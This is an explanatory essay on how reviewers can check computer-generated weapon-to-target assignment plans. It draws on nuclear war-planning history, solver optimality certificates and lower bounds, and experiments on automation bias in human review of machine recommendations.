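The most thorough outside review of SIOP-62 came before the plan was finished. President Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha with two associates, George Rathjens and Herbert Scoville. They attended briefings from 3 to 5 November 1960, and Kistiakowsky reported to Eisenhower late that month. According to the National Security Archive, General Thomas Power, who ran both the joint staff and the Strategic Air Command, cooperated only after a letter from the president gave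 Kistiakowsky roughly the same authority as the defense secretary.

The visitors had three days rather than ten seconds, but the plan had 1,043 aim points, according to *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007). Three eight-hour days would have allowed about 83 seconds for each, so they had little choice but to examine the method instead of going through the plan line by line.

The staff had stressed its objective procedures and machine calculations, but *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* reported that so many steps involved judgment that the calculations seemed "of very secondary importance". The computer produced two important parts of the plan that were then redone by hand. Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, found the logic of assigning weapons to targets "not wholly clear", even with staff on hand to explain it. A separate Navy inquiry that October had concluded that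 the Strategic Air Command used computers for less than 5 percent of its targeting work.

Kistiakowsky nonetheless advised Eisenhower to put the plan into effect. The staff was following its directives, he wrote, and with so many weapons, poor assignments had "no grave consequences". But he worried about planners using the same procedure for the smaller force that might survive a Soviet attack. Inefficient assignments would make that force look weaker than it was, and the calculations would become "evidence" that the country needed more weapons.

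The running example shows how this could happen. A commander who sees only Plan 1, in which four drones leave 7.4 points, might reasonably ask for a fifth. If the fifth drone is like C, the best way to add it to Plan 1 is to send it to T3, which lowers the total to 5.0. That is still worse than the 4.8 points Plan 2 leaves with the original four drones.

Kistiakowsky's other main criticism was of the damage criteria, which define what counts as destroying a target. The planners counted only blast damage and ignored fire, heat and radiation. By these criteria, destroying a city like Nagasaki would take three 80-kiloton weapons, with a total of about 11 times the explosive power of the bomb that devastated Nagasaki in 1945. He also questioned assigning five weapons to military targets in a retaliatory strike, presumably because the bombers might already have left.

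A coverage table can't reveal a fault of this kind, because the figures in its last column already assume a definition of success. Suppose D has a 0.4 chance of destroying target T1 but a 0.6 chance of putting it out of action for a day, which is all the commander needs. If success means putting T1 out of action for a day, B and D together have at least a 0.92 chance of success, and Plan 2 meets the floor it failed before, even though the drone assignments are the same.

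The planners also grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands" and chose one aim point for each group. This was sensible, since one nuclear weapon could destroy an airfield and the headquarters next to it. But the basic assignment formula doesn't allow for one weapon affecting several targets, and a table of aim points can leave out much of what the weapons will hit. Kistiakowsky noted that some urban and military targets were close enough for the planners to treat them as one. If the table listed such a pair only as "airfield", a reviewer wouldn't know that the weapon would also hit a city.

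One of the sharpest objections came from General David Shoup, the Marine commandant, at a briefing where a chart showed that the attack would kill tens of millions of Chinese. He asked whether there was an option to leave China out if it was not in the war. Power reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan". Shoup's service had the smallest part in nuclear war, and he probably knew less than anyone else at the table about how the planners had matched weapons with targets. He could still raise the objection without any mathematics, because the chart broke down the deaths by country.

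### The civilian review of 1989 to 1991

About thirty years later, Pentagon civilians led by Franklin Miller examined the SIOP's successors and found similar problems on a larger scale. In the best-known example, planners had aimed 69 warheads at a single Soviet missile-defence site (Tannenwald, 2020, *Reining in Nuclear War Planners*, a review of Kaplan's *The Bomb*).

A coverage table would have made that row hard to miss. Even if each warhead had only a 10 percent chance of destroying the site, 34 would be enough to meet a floor of 97 percent. For 69 to be the right number, each would need a chance of about 5 percent. The site was built to shoot down warheads, so the planners may have meant many of them to use up its interceptors, in which case the chances are not independent and this calculation is too simple. Even so, a reviewer who did the calculation would have known to ask what the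 staff assumed about the defences.

According to Kaplan's *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation* (2022), one of Miller's assistants asked an officer on the joint staff whether cuts under a coming arms treaty would prevent the force from doing its job. The officer replied that the staff didn't do that sort of analysis and was prohibited from setting requirements or judging whether an attack would be militarily effective. It aimed all the weapons it had at all the targets on the list. General Jack Chain, who headed the Strategic Air Command, told Congress in 1990 that he needed 10,000 weapons because there were 10,000 targets.

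The basic assignment formula has the same feature. Its constraint requires every weapon to go to some target, so if a reviewer gave the solver ten more drones, it would assign all ten, and the surviving value would fall a little further with each one. The coverage table would keep looking better, with no sign that the commander could have stopped earlier.

Miller's group needed extensive access to learn this. Over about two years, they worked inside the Pentagon and travelled to see the planners, whom they could question directly. Kaplan writes that details of the plan struck both Miller and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, which suggests that the group had Cheney's support. According to Tannenwald, this was the first effective effort to cut the plan back, and it led to the largest reductions in the arsenal up to that time.

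### Whether the assignments or the criteria were at fault

In 1960 the faults seem to have been mainly in the criteria. Kistiakowsky found that the staff was following its orders. According to a Defense Department study of industrial targets, the forces on alert were "meeting but not excessively meeting" the required damage. If that is right, a perfect solver given the same floors, definition of damage and target list would have produced much the same overkill more efficiently.

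On the other side, Burr reports that the plan averaged an 85 percent assurance that the weapons needed for each target would arrive, while the Joint Chiefs had asked for 75 percent. Burke blamed how the staff interpreted its instructions. Part of the excess may be unavoidable, though, because planners can't assign a fraction of a weapon. One bomber with a 70 percent chance of arriving falls short of 75 percent, but adding a second like it raises the chance that at least one arrives to 91 percent.

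The assignments are still largely secret. Censors removed most of Kistiakowsky's description of how the staff matched weapons with targets, and the government has never declassified a SIOP. Outsiders can therefore judge the criteria far better than the assignments, so they may overestimate how much of the problem lay in the criteria.

For the later plan, the two are harder to separate. Kaplan calls it a "discombobulated aggregate of compartmentalized calculations". Each calculation might have followed its own rule, as each pairing in Plan 1 does, without anyone being responsible for checking the combined result. Tannenwald also notes that when presidents asked for limited options, the Strategic Air Command did not follow the guidance. Officers ignored the criteria they had received, rather than making an arithmetic error or choosing a bad floor, and a reviewer could discover this only by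 comparing the plan with the president's instructions.

Finding the faults didn't always lead to a better plan. Eisenhower said that SIOP-62 "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but he was about to leave office, and the plan took effect in April 1961. The criticism didn't change Power's mind. The next version, SIOP-63, gave the president more options but kept a 90 percent minimum for severe damage to nuclear sites, and it assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area.

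Access also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will object. *Principals with Agency* (2022), a study of how American civilian leaders deal with military advice, found that the Obama administration had credible rival expertise on nuclear policy and still adopted what the military preferred. The study attributes this mostly to politics, since opposing military advice hurts leaders politically and accepting it protects them from blame if things go wrong. Its cases concern national policy, so they are only indirect evidence about operators. But a junior operator who finds that Plan 2 falls 0.02 below the commander's floor may also find it easier to press "approve", unless someone with the authority to change the floor is available.

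## Checking whether a better plan exists

By this point a reviewer may know that Plan 2 uses sound inputs, breaks no rule and covers the important targets, but not whether another plan would leave less than its 4.8 points. The reviewer can confirm the 4.8 with four multiplications and two additions, but confirming that no plan beats it means ruling out 53 others, or about 10^20 with 20 drones and 10 targets.

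### What hardness rules out

Anyone who claims that some plan leaves 4.9 or less can prove it by producing the plan, so the question is in the class NP. Another class, co-NP, contains the questions where a "no" comes with quickly checkable evidence. Nobody has found short evidence that works for every "no" in the assignment problem, and there is good reason to doubt that it exists. Because the problem is NP-complete, such evidence would mean that every problem in NP has short evidence for its "no" answers. NP and co-NP would then be identical, which most theorists doubt but nobody has disproved.

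The problem stays hard even when each weapon is as likely to hit one target as another. A blog post, *Weapon-target assignment problem*, proves this for two targets of equal value. The best plan then makes the two targets' chances of survival as close to equal as possible. If three weapons miss with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, it is easy to see that the first two should go to one target and the third to the other, since 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. With a long list of weapons, finding an even split is as hard as finding numbers in a list that multiply to a given product, which is an NP-complete problem.

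No known method gives a short proof of optimality in every case, but it is still possible to check the quality of a particular plan. A reviewer can show that a plan is not the best by producing a better one, and a solver can show that a plan is nearly the best by proving that no plan can score much better. In many cases, the solver can prove that the plan is the best, and a small program can check the proof.

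### How far solvers have come

A *lower bound* is a number that no feasible plan's surviving value can fall below. The *optimality gap* is a plan's surviving value minus the best known lower bound, so a gap of zero proves that no feasible plan is better. Papers usually give the gap as a percentage.

The largest square case that Ahuja and colleagues solved exactly, with 80 weapons and 80 targets, took a little over 16 hours (58,477 seconds). Their heuristic came within 0.0008 percent of the best result for 200 weapons and 200 targets in 1.1 seconds. Andersen, Pavlikov and Toffolo (2022), in *Weapon-target assignment problem*, handled up to 1,500 weapons and 1,000 targets within two hours, with optimality gaps of up to 2 percent. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, found exact solutions in seconds to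 problems that had previously taken hours, and their method scaled to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop.

In a paper dated 1 December 2026, Pytlak and colleagues report these times for their version of that method on an ordinary desktop computer:

| Weapons | Targets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0.017 seconds |
| 400 | 400 | 0.54 seconds |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 22 seconds |
| 7,500 | 5,000 | 19 minutes |
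| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 minutes |

Solving for 80 weapons and 80 targets is more than three million times faster than in 2003, although the computer is much newer and the test case may differ. The jump from 22 seconds to 19 minutes comes from adding weapons without adding targets. When weapons are scarce, most targets get no more than one, and the problem is close to the easy version in which every weapon-target pairing has a fixed value. A surplus of weapons creates far more combinations to consider.

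Pytlak and colleagues report no optimality gaps for their largest runs. They also acknowledge that their method's shortcut of rounding fractional answers up to whole assignments does not guarantee the best plan. The 10,000-weapon plan is probably very good, but the published figures don't prove it.

A much smaller case in the same paper is a better reason for caution. With five weapons and five targets, one method returned a plan with a surviving value of 87.6, while another found a better one with 43.1. The paper attributes minor differences between its methods to approximation, but that can hardly explain a twofold difference. The first method had stopped after one round of search, and it also reached 43.1 when given a better starting point. A program could have scored all 3,125 possible plans almost instantly and shown that a better one existed.

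All these records come from invented data. Ahuja and colleagues drew their probabilities at random between 0.6 and 0.9 because real data is classified. Real forces may have weapons that are useless against many targets, and outsiders can't tell whether that makes their problems easier or harder.

The records also apply only to the static problem. In the dynamic problem, an exact policy has to cover every combination of surviving and destroyed targets, and 100 targets have about 10^30 combinations. Pytlak and colleagues avoid this by re-solving a simpler problem after each round, and they write that an effective method for the version with uncertainty "remains an open issue". They give randomly appearing targets as the reason for their work, but no new target appears after the first round in their tests.

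Extra constraints are another problem. Pytlak and colleagues found that the fastest method was much harder to extend with new constraints than a slower one that approximates the formula with straight lines. Such constraints can also slow a solver enormously, as they did in Shin and colleagues' missile-defence simulation.

Checking is hardest when the drones divide the targets among themselves. In *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), each vehicle has data on its own weapons and the shared list of target values, but not on the other vehicles' weapons. The vehicles bid for targets according to how much value each weapon would remove, and settle conflicts by exchanging messages. No vehicle has the full table of probabilities, so none can calculate a lower bound for the whole force. Broken links make checking harder still. According to *CC-OPI* (2026), a study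 of drone swarms with unreliable communications, drones with different information may choose conflicting tasks or leave some undone. A reviewer on the ground could collect all the data and check the result centrally, but a force with links good enough for that could probably have planned centrally too.

### Trying small changes

The easiest way to look for a better plan is to change the one on the screen. From Plan 1 there are eleven small changes: seven ways to move one drone to another target and four ways to exchange two drones. None of the seven moves lowers the surviving value. Exchanging A and B lowers it to 6.9, and exchanging B and C lowers it to 6.36. A program that takes the best change and then repeats the search goes through these steps:

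| Step | T1 | T2 | T3 | Surviving value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | A | C, D | B | 7.4 |
| Exchange B and C | A | B, D | C | 6.36 |
| Exchange A and B | B | A, D | C | 4.96 |
| Move D to T1 | B, D | A | C | 4.8 |

Three changes turn Plan 1 into Plan 2. Each affects only two targets, so anyone can confirm the gain by recalculating two rows of the coverage table, without trusting the solver. A reviewer may also spot a good exchange by eye, much as people often see a shorter route on a map. Checking every possible change by hand takes longer. With 20 drones and 10 targets, there are up to 190 exchanges and 180 moves, so at 20 seconds each a person would need about two hours for one round, while a computer needs a few thousandths of a second.

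When the program finds a better plan, it should run that plan through the feasibility checker before showing it to anyone. The solver may have excluded the exchange because it breaks a rule that the program lacks. If the new plan passes, the original was not the best, and a large gain suggests that the solver stopped early or has a fault.

If the program finds no improvement, the plan may still be poor. Suppose three drones face three targets worth 10 each, with these probabilities of success:

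| Drone | First target | Second target | Third target |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Sending X to the first target, Y to the second and Z to the third leaves 15 points. Exchanging any two drones leaves 16, because one gets a much better target and the other a nearly hopeless one. Moving a single drone leaves at least 16. But moving all three, with X going to the second target, Y to the third and Z to the first, leaves only 6. A search that tries one move or exchange at a time stops at 15 without finding this plan.

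Exchanges between two targets can stall, so Ahuja and colleagues searched for chains of exchanges involving up to eight targets. Most of the chains that helped were still two-target exchanges, which suggests that trying these is worthwhile. In their test with 80 weapons and 20 targets, the search started from a plan whose surviving value was 2.33 percent above the best and closed the gap completely.

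### Comparing the plan with a simple rival

A reviewer can also use a second program to compute a plan independently. The greedy method is the obvious choice because it is fast and simple. It repeatedly chooses the available pairing that removes the most value at that moment. In the example, its four choices produce Plan 1 and remove 9, 4, 1.6 and 1 points on average, for a total of 15.6, compared with 18.2 for Plan 2.

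A solver's plan that scores worse than the greedy plan needs an explanation, such as a rule the greedy program ignored. But beating the greedy plan is a weak test, because a plan that leaves 7.0 points would pass even though that is 2.2 more than necessary.

Under certain conditions, the greedy method is guaranteed to remove at least half as much value as the best plan. *Submodular Maximization using Test Scores* (2016) proves this for the rule that chooses the largest gain at each step. *Online Submodular Maximization* (2018) notes that the guarantee is also exactly one half for a simpler rule, which takes the items in a fixed order and makes the best available choice for each.

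To see why, suppose the commander could use every drone twice, carrying out the greedy plan first and then the best plan on top of it. When the greedy method places a drone, the drone removes at least as much value as it would have removed at that moment from its target in the best plan. Each additional weapon on a target removes less than it would have removed earlier, so no drone removes more on its second use than on its first. The two plans together therefore remove at most twice the greedy total, and the best plan alone can't remove more than both together.

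The worst case can happen with just two drones and two targets, each target worth 10 points. Drone X always destroys whichever target it attacks, while drone Y always destroys the first but can't reach the second. The greedy method may send X to the first target, which leaves Y with nothing useful to do. That plan removes 10 points, but sending X to the second target and Y to the first would remove 20.

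The guarantee is useless for Plan 1 because it implies only that no plan removes more than 31.2 points, and the targets are worth 23 in total. The guarantee is more informative when the force is small compared with the target list. If the greedy plan removes 300 points out of 1,000, no plan can remove more than 600, so at least 400 must survive.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions about the model. An extra weapon must never reduce the total value removed, its contribution must shrink as others join it, and the only restriction must be that each weapon goes to at most one target. *A Poisson Process for Submodular Maximization* (2026) sets out the same structure for dividing items among players, where the items correspond to weapons and the players to targets. The basic formula meets these conditions, but real strikes may not. If smoke from B's warhead blinds D, adding B can make the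 result worse. A jamming drone may achieve nothing alone but a great deal when another drone follows it, so its contribution grows instead of shrinking. Coverage floors add restrictions that the proof doesn't allow for.

More elaborate methods have better guarantees. *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* (2018) credits Vondrák with a randomized method from 2008 that reaches $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best. Running the simple rule many times may be more useful to a reviewer. If the drones choose in the order A, B, C, D, each taking the target where it removes the most value, the plan leaves 6.36. In the order B, A, C, D, the same rule produces Plan 2. A program can try thousands of orders in a moment and keep the best plan it finds.

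### A lower bound that a person can calculate

An operator can show that a plan is bad by finding a better one, but proving that it is good requires a lower bound on the target value that any plan must leave surviving. Ahuja and colleagues describe a bound simple enough to compute by hand. It assumes that every weapon is as effective against each target as the best weapon available for that target. This imaginary force is at least as effective as the real one, so no real plan can leave less value surviving than the imaginary force's best plan. Because the imaginary weapons are identical, the greedy method finds that best plan exactly.

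In the example, every drone in the imaginary force has a 0.9 chance against T1, 0.8 against T2 and 0.6 against T3. The best plan for this force sends one drone to T1, two to T2 and one to T3, which leaves 1.0 + 0.32 + 2.0 = 3.32 points. No plan for the real drones can leave less, so Plan 2, at 4.8, is at most 1.48 points above the best possible result. Plan 1 could be as much as 4.08 points above it, which is a good reason to run the solver again.

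In Ahuja and colleagues' tests, a program calculated this bound in under a thousandth of a second. The bound was 0.9 percent below the best result with 40 weapons and 80 targets, but 47 percent below it with 40 weapons and 10 targets, because the imaginary force can send several excellent weapons to every target when weapons far outnumber targets. Their most accurate bound took less than two seconds and was never more than 2.12 percent below the best result in the same tests.

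Percentages also depend on what the software measures. Plan 1 leaves 54 percent more target value than the best plan but removes 86 percent as much, and a vendor could truthfully display either figure. A gap stated in points of target value is harder to misread.

### Proving that Plan 2 is the best

Adding a penalty for each drone used gives a better lower bound. Suppose the penalty is 3 points for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 0.7 for D. The solver supplies these penalties, and the reviewer doesn't have to know how it found them.

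The checking program looks at the targets one at a time. For each target, it considers every possible group of drones, including none at all, and adds the target's surviving value to the prices of the drones in the group. It may use the same drone for more than one target. It then keeps the lowest total for each target:

| Target | Cheapest group | Surviving value | Prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
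| T1 | B, D | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| T2 | A | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| T3 | C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

For T1, the alternatives include A alone, with a total of 4.0 (1.0 + 3.0), and B alone, with a total of 3.0 (2.0 + 1.0). Both totals are higher than the total for B and D together. The program compares 16 groups for T1, 16 for T2 and only 8 for T3, because D can't reach T3.

For any plan that uses all four drones, each target's total is its surviving value plus the prices of the drones assigned to it. Because the plan uses each drone exactly once, these totals add up to the plan's surviving value plus 6.7, the sum of the four prices. Each target's total is at least the lowest one listed for it in the table, so the sum is at least 2.9 + 4.6 + 4.0 = 11.5. The plan's surviving value is therefore at least 11.5 − 6.7 = 4.8. Plan 2 leaves exactly 4.8, so the four prices are a certificate that no plan is better.

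In symbols, with a price $\lambda_i$ for each weapon and $S$ standing for a group of weapons, the bound is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \min_{S}\left(V_j\prod_{i\in S}(1-p_{ij})+\sum_{i\in S}\lambda_i\right)-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lambda_i$$

The bound holds for any prices, so wrong prices can weaken it but can't make a bad plan look optimal. If every drone has a price of 0, the bound is 1.2, and if every drone has a price of 1 point, it is 3.6. A reviewer can therefore accept prices from an untrusted solver, as long as they trust the program that does the arithmetic.

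The same prices also give a bound when a drone is lost or an input changes. If A breaks down before launch, the prices of the three remaining drones sum to 3.7, and the lowest total for each target can't fall. Any plan without A must therefore leave at least 11.5 − 3.7 = 7.8 points, so losing A leaves at least 3 more points. When an input changes, the bound is still valid but usually weaker. If B's chance against T1 turns out to be 0.5 instead of 0.8, the lowest total for T1 rises to 4.0 and the bound to 5.9. Plan 2 now leaves 6.6, so the reviewer knows it is at most 0.7 points from the best without rerunning the solver.

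For four drones, listing all the groups takes almost as much work as listing all 54 plans. For 20 drones and 10 targets, there are about 10 million groups but 10^20 plans, and a computer can go through the groups in about a second. With 100 drones, there are about 10^30 groups for each target, too many to list. The program can instead allow fractions of a drone, which makes the calculation much easier. Allowing fractions can lower the lowest total for a target but never raise it, so the bound is still valid, though it may be weaker.

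Modern solvers already produce prices like these as they run. Pytlak and colleagues' solver starts with a few possible groups of weapons for each target and finds the best mixture of them, allowing fractions, which gives each weapon a price. It then looks for a group worth adding at those prices, adds it, and repeats the process until no such group remains. Saving the final prices for a reviewer should take very little extra work.

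In some problems, even the best prices give a bound lower than any real plan can achieve, so a gap remains even if the plan on the screen is the best. The solver can then split the problem into cases, such as "D attacks T1" and "D attacks something else", and find separate prices for each. The certificate becomes a tree of cases with a set of prices at the end of every branch. In the worst problems, the number of branches, and therefore the size of the certificate, grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

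### Proof logs for larger problems

The price check is a simple example of a more general method, in which a solver supplies evidence with every answer. Such a solver is called a certifying algorithm. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) uses similar certificates to confirm answers to linear programs, which allow fractions and in which every formula is a weighted sum. For problems that need whole numbers, the solver writes a proof log, which records each step of its reasoning for a separate program to check.

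Such a log is useful partly because most solvers round their numbers. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) explain in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* that nearly all solvers of this type use approximate arithmetic with small tolerances, so they can't guarantee their results or produce certificates that others can verify. Version 10.0 of their free solver SCIP, released in November 2025, added an exact mode that can write a certificate.

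The certificate states the problem, the plan and the claimed bounds, then lists the steps that prove the bounds. SCIP uses only three kinds of step. It can multiply known inequalities by positive numbers and add them up, round a limit when only whole numbers are possible, or split the problem into two cases and keep any conclusion that holds in both. Each step is easy to check, and there is a checker with a computer-checked proof that it works correctly.

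The exact mode is much slower, by a factor of around ten according to Hojny and colleagues. Of the 350 test runs that at least one version of SCIP finished within two hours, the standard version finished 342 and the exact mode finished 161. The certificate also leaves out most of the simplification that SCIP does before searching.

In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025) combined standard solvers with one that writes proofs, and ran the combination on 1,786 optimization problems. The proofs showed that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, had wrongly reported finding the best answer on four problems. An earlier exact version of SCIP also gave four wrong results, so exact arithmetic does not prevent every mistake. Such errors seem to be rare, but without the proofs they would have been indistinguishable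 from correct answers.

Writing the proofs added a median of about 11 percent to the solving time. Checking them took a median of almost six times the solving time, and the checker finished 712 of 741 proofs within its ten-hour limit. A reviewer may therefore wait longer for the check than for the plan.

Checking worked better on the small problems in Pandey's *The Refutation Gap* (2026). The project looked for the smallest logic circuits for certain calculations, and 121 of its results rested only on a solver's report that nothing smaller existed. A separate checker confirmed 111 of them, and a simple counting argument settled the other ten. Checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. The typical proof was about a megabyte, but the largest was 301 megabytes and took more than seven minutes to check. Pandey also had to switch solvers because the checker rejected the default solver's proofs.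 Small obstacles like that could easily lead a developer to leave certificates out.

Dividing a large problem can keep its proofs manageable. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) describes a problem in pure mathematics for which a single certificate would have exceeded a terabyte. The researchers split the problem into 38 parts, and the official checker verified all 38 certificates in 33 minutes of computing time. The certificates don't prove that the parts cover the whole problem, so that needs a separate check.

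Some of these tools are becoming standard. Pandey notes that the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a contest for solvers of optimization problems made up of yes-or-no choices, has a track that requires certificates of optimality. *PBLean* (2026) lets users check the same kind of certificate in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

Weapon-assignment research has not yet adopted certificates. Neither Ahuja and colleagues nor Pytlak and colleagues describe giving the user one, although both calculate lower bounds. SCIP's exact mode can't take the basic formula because it accepts only linear models, and the formula multiplies probabilities. A developer could make the problem linear by rewriting it as a choice among groups of weapons, but would then have to prove that the solver had not overlooked a useful group. The price check does that for each target. A dedicated checker based on it would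 probably be short enough for a person to read and much easier to trust than a general-purpose solver.

### What the proof doesn't cover

The proof that Plan 2 is the best covers only plans that send all four drones at once. Suppose the force sends A, B and C as in Plan 2 but holds D back until the results are known. D then attacks T1 if it is still standing, or T2 if only T1 is gone. A, B and C alone leave 5.6 points on average. T1 survives 20 percent of the time, and D then removes 4 points. In another 16 percent of cases, T1 is gone but T2 survives, and D removes 3.2. On average, the force leaves 5.6 − 0.8 − 0.51 = 4.29 points, which is less than the 4.8 minimum for plans that send all four at once.

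The certificate is still correct, because the model never included the option of waiting to see the results. A reviewer who sees "proved optimal" should therefore ask which options the solver could choose from. The proof also doesn't show whether the inputs were right.

The same limit applies when software turns an order into an optimization model. *RPX* (2026) presents a system that certifies changes AI agents make to such models, for example when they rewrite a model to make it faster to solve. The certificate covers the relation between two sets of formulas and numbers. Checking that the formulas faithfully express an instruction in ordinary language requires "separate validation". An operator who gives the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator a spoken order would be relying on that translation, and a proof about the resulting model can't show whether the software interpreted the order correctly.

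Many reviewers will have no certificate. The field has long used heuristics because, for much of that time, the problem couldn't be solved exactly. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), a design for the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, uses them and gives the problem's NP-completeness as the reason. A report from the Naval Research Laboratory lists four methods for allocating weapons, all variations on the greedy method. The public descriptions of Maven don't mention a lower bound or a certificate.

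A buyer can keep a heuristic planner and use a separate program to calculate a lower bound from the same model and compare it with each plan the heuristic returns. But the buyer needs access to the values, probabilities and constraints that the planner used, and a vendor may consider those proprietary.

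## How often people catch a bad plan

A reviewer without a certificate or a lower bound must rely on their own judgment. Psychologists have tested that judgment by giving people computer recommendations that are sometimes wrong. In the closest recent experiment, people rejected about 72 percent of the wrong recommendations and accepted the rest. Explaining the computer's reasoning hardly changed that rate. The task was far simpler than approving an assignment plan.

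The *correct rejection* rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer refuses, and the *hit rate* is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer accepts. Both are needed to describe a reviewer, because someone who refuses every plan catches all the bad ones but also rejects all the good ones. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough.

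### Thirty pilots and a bad route

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports the oldest of these experiments, which is also one of the most realistic. Thirty airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines, rerouted aircraft around storms in four cases. They used weather maps and a program that calculated fuel and arrival times for any route.

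Ten pilots had to draw every new route themselves. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools, and the computer proposed a route at the start of each case.

In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers knew that the computer's proposal was poor. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it sent the aircraft east, between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. A route to the west was better. One pilot in the drawing group chose the eastern route, as did three in the group that could request routes and four in the group that received a proposal automatically.

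With groups this small, the difference could be luck, so the pilots' reasoning is more informative than the count. If the five pilots in the drawing and automatic groups who chose the eastern route had been divided between those groups at random, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur about 30 percent of the time.

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five in the drawing group and three in the request group. Several pilots in the automatic group considered the western route but ruled it out because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They then chose the computer's route without examining its risks as closely. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen.

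A reviewer could make the same mistake with the four drones. Suppose the screen shows Plan 1, and the reviewer sensibly asks for an alternative and gets Plan 2. They notice that Plan 2 takes the strongest drone off the most valuable target, so they reject it and approve Plan 1. They have chosen the worse plan because they never tested Plan 1 as a whole the way they tested Plan 2.

Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is too shallow a label for this behaviour, and their first case supports them. All 30 pilots went north of a storm. Of the 20 with a route-finding tool, 18 took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten who drew their own chose that route, and six stayed farther away. Drawing a route leg by leg made them zoom in on the point where they had to turn, where they could see how near the storm was. Those with the tool mostly looked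 at the finished route on a national map. Both routes were acceptable, but the pilots who drew their own had thought more about what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

Pilots who drew routes by hand also made poor choices. In the second case, four of the ten pilots in the drawing group went south into headwinds, using about 3 percent more fuel and taking eight minutes longer than on the northern route. Three pilots in the group had not looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots with a route-finding tool, 19 went north. In the San Antonio case, one pilot who drew his own route went all the way around the storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. The one pilot in that group who chose the bad eastern route found it without a suggestion from the computer.

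The fourth case had no agreed answer. A third of the pilots took a slightly longer route south of a storm for extra safety, while most of the others went north to save time and fuel. If experienced people disagree this much about a sound plan, a reviewer may reject one without having found a fault in it.

Smith, McCoy and Layton published a follow-up in 1997 that added 27 airline dispatchers to the 30 pilots. They reached a similar conclusion, that an early suggestion from the computer affected how people assessed the situation and compared the alternatives.

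These studies resemble a reviewer's task in that professionals had to judge a whole plan in realistic weather. But each plan covered a single aircraft, nobody was limited to ten seconds, and each person saw only one proposal that the researchers had picked for being bad. The figure of four pilots out of ten is therefore a poor estimate of how often people go wrong, although the studies do show how they can.

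### Choosing between two plans

Later experiments used many more decisions and simpler tasks. In Mercado, Rupp and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), participants directed several unmanned vehicles. For every mission, a program offered two plans and marked one as its top recommendation, but that plan was wrong in three of every eight missions. Someone who always accepted the top recommendation would have been right 62.5 percent of the time.

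*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, describes a study in which participants saw a plan alone, the plan with reasons, or the plan with reasons and what was uncertain, such as how fog might affect a vehicle's speed. When the top recommendation was right, participants accepted it 87 percent of the time with reasons and 89 percent with uncertainty added. Giving reasons raised acceptance by 11 percent over the plan alone. Participants were also best at refusing wrong recommendations when they saw both the reasons and the uncertainty.

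This is close to choosing between Plan 1 and Plan 2, since people had to weigh several factors and compare complete plans. They also had to follow a commander's intentions. But the second plan was always on the screen, so nobody had to wonder whether an alternative existed.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency Improves the Accuracy of Automation Use*, used a smaller task and measured performance more thoroughly. They asked 131 students to choose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. The students had to compare the vehicles on arrival time, ease of detection and fuel use, which had different weights. Conditions along the route, such as rain, could change a vehicle's scores.

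A program called the Recommender labelled one vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. It was right on 75 percent of missions. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B. The basic display showed how important each factor was. The fuller display also showed how the Recommender had calculated each score and which conditions it had taken into account. Every student completed 100 missions with each display.

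With the basic display, students accepted 85 to 87 percent of the right recommendations and refused 72 percent of the wrong ones. With the fuller display, the figures were 91 and 73 percent. For 100 recommendations, that works out roughly as follows:

| Recommendation and response | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 65 | 68 |
| Right, refused | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong, refused | 18 | 18 |
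| Wrong, accepted | 7 | 7 |

With the explanation, people rejected fewer good recommendations, but they still accepted almost the same number of bad ones.

That result is discouraging because the students could have found some of the Recommender's errors on the fuller display. When the Recommender was wrong, it had either left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. If it had left one out, the condition's symbol was missing from the chart, and the students could have found the omission by comparing the chart with the map. Such an omission is much like the cloud over T2, which was missing from the solver's data. An interface that lists what the model includes gives a reviewer a similar chance to find an omission, but the students' results suggest that many reviewers will not take it.

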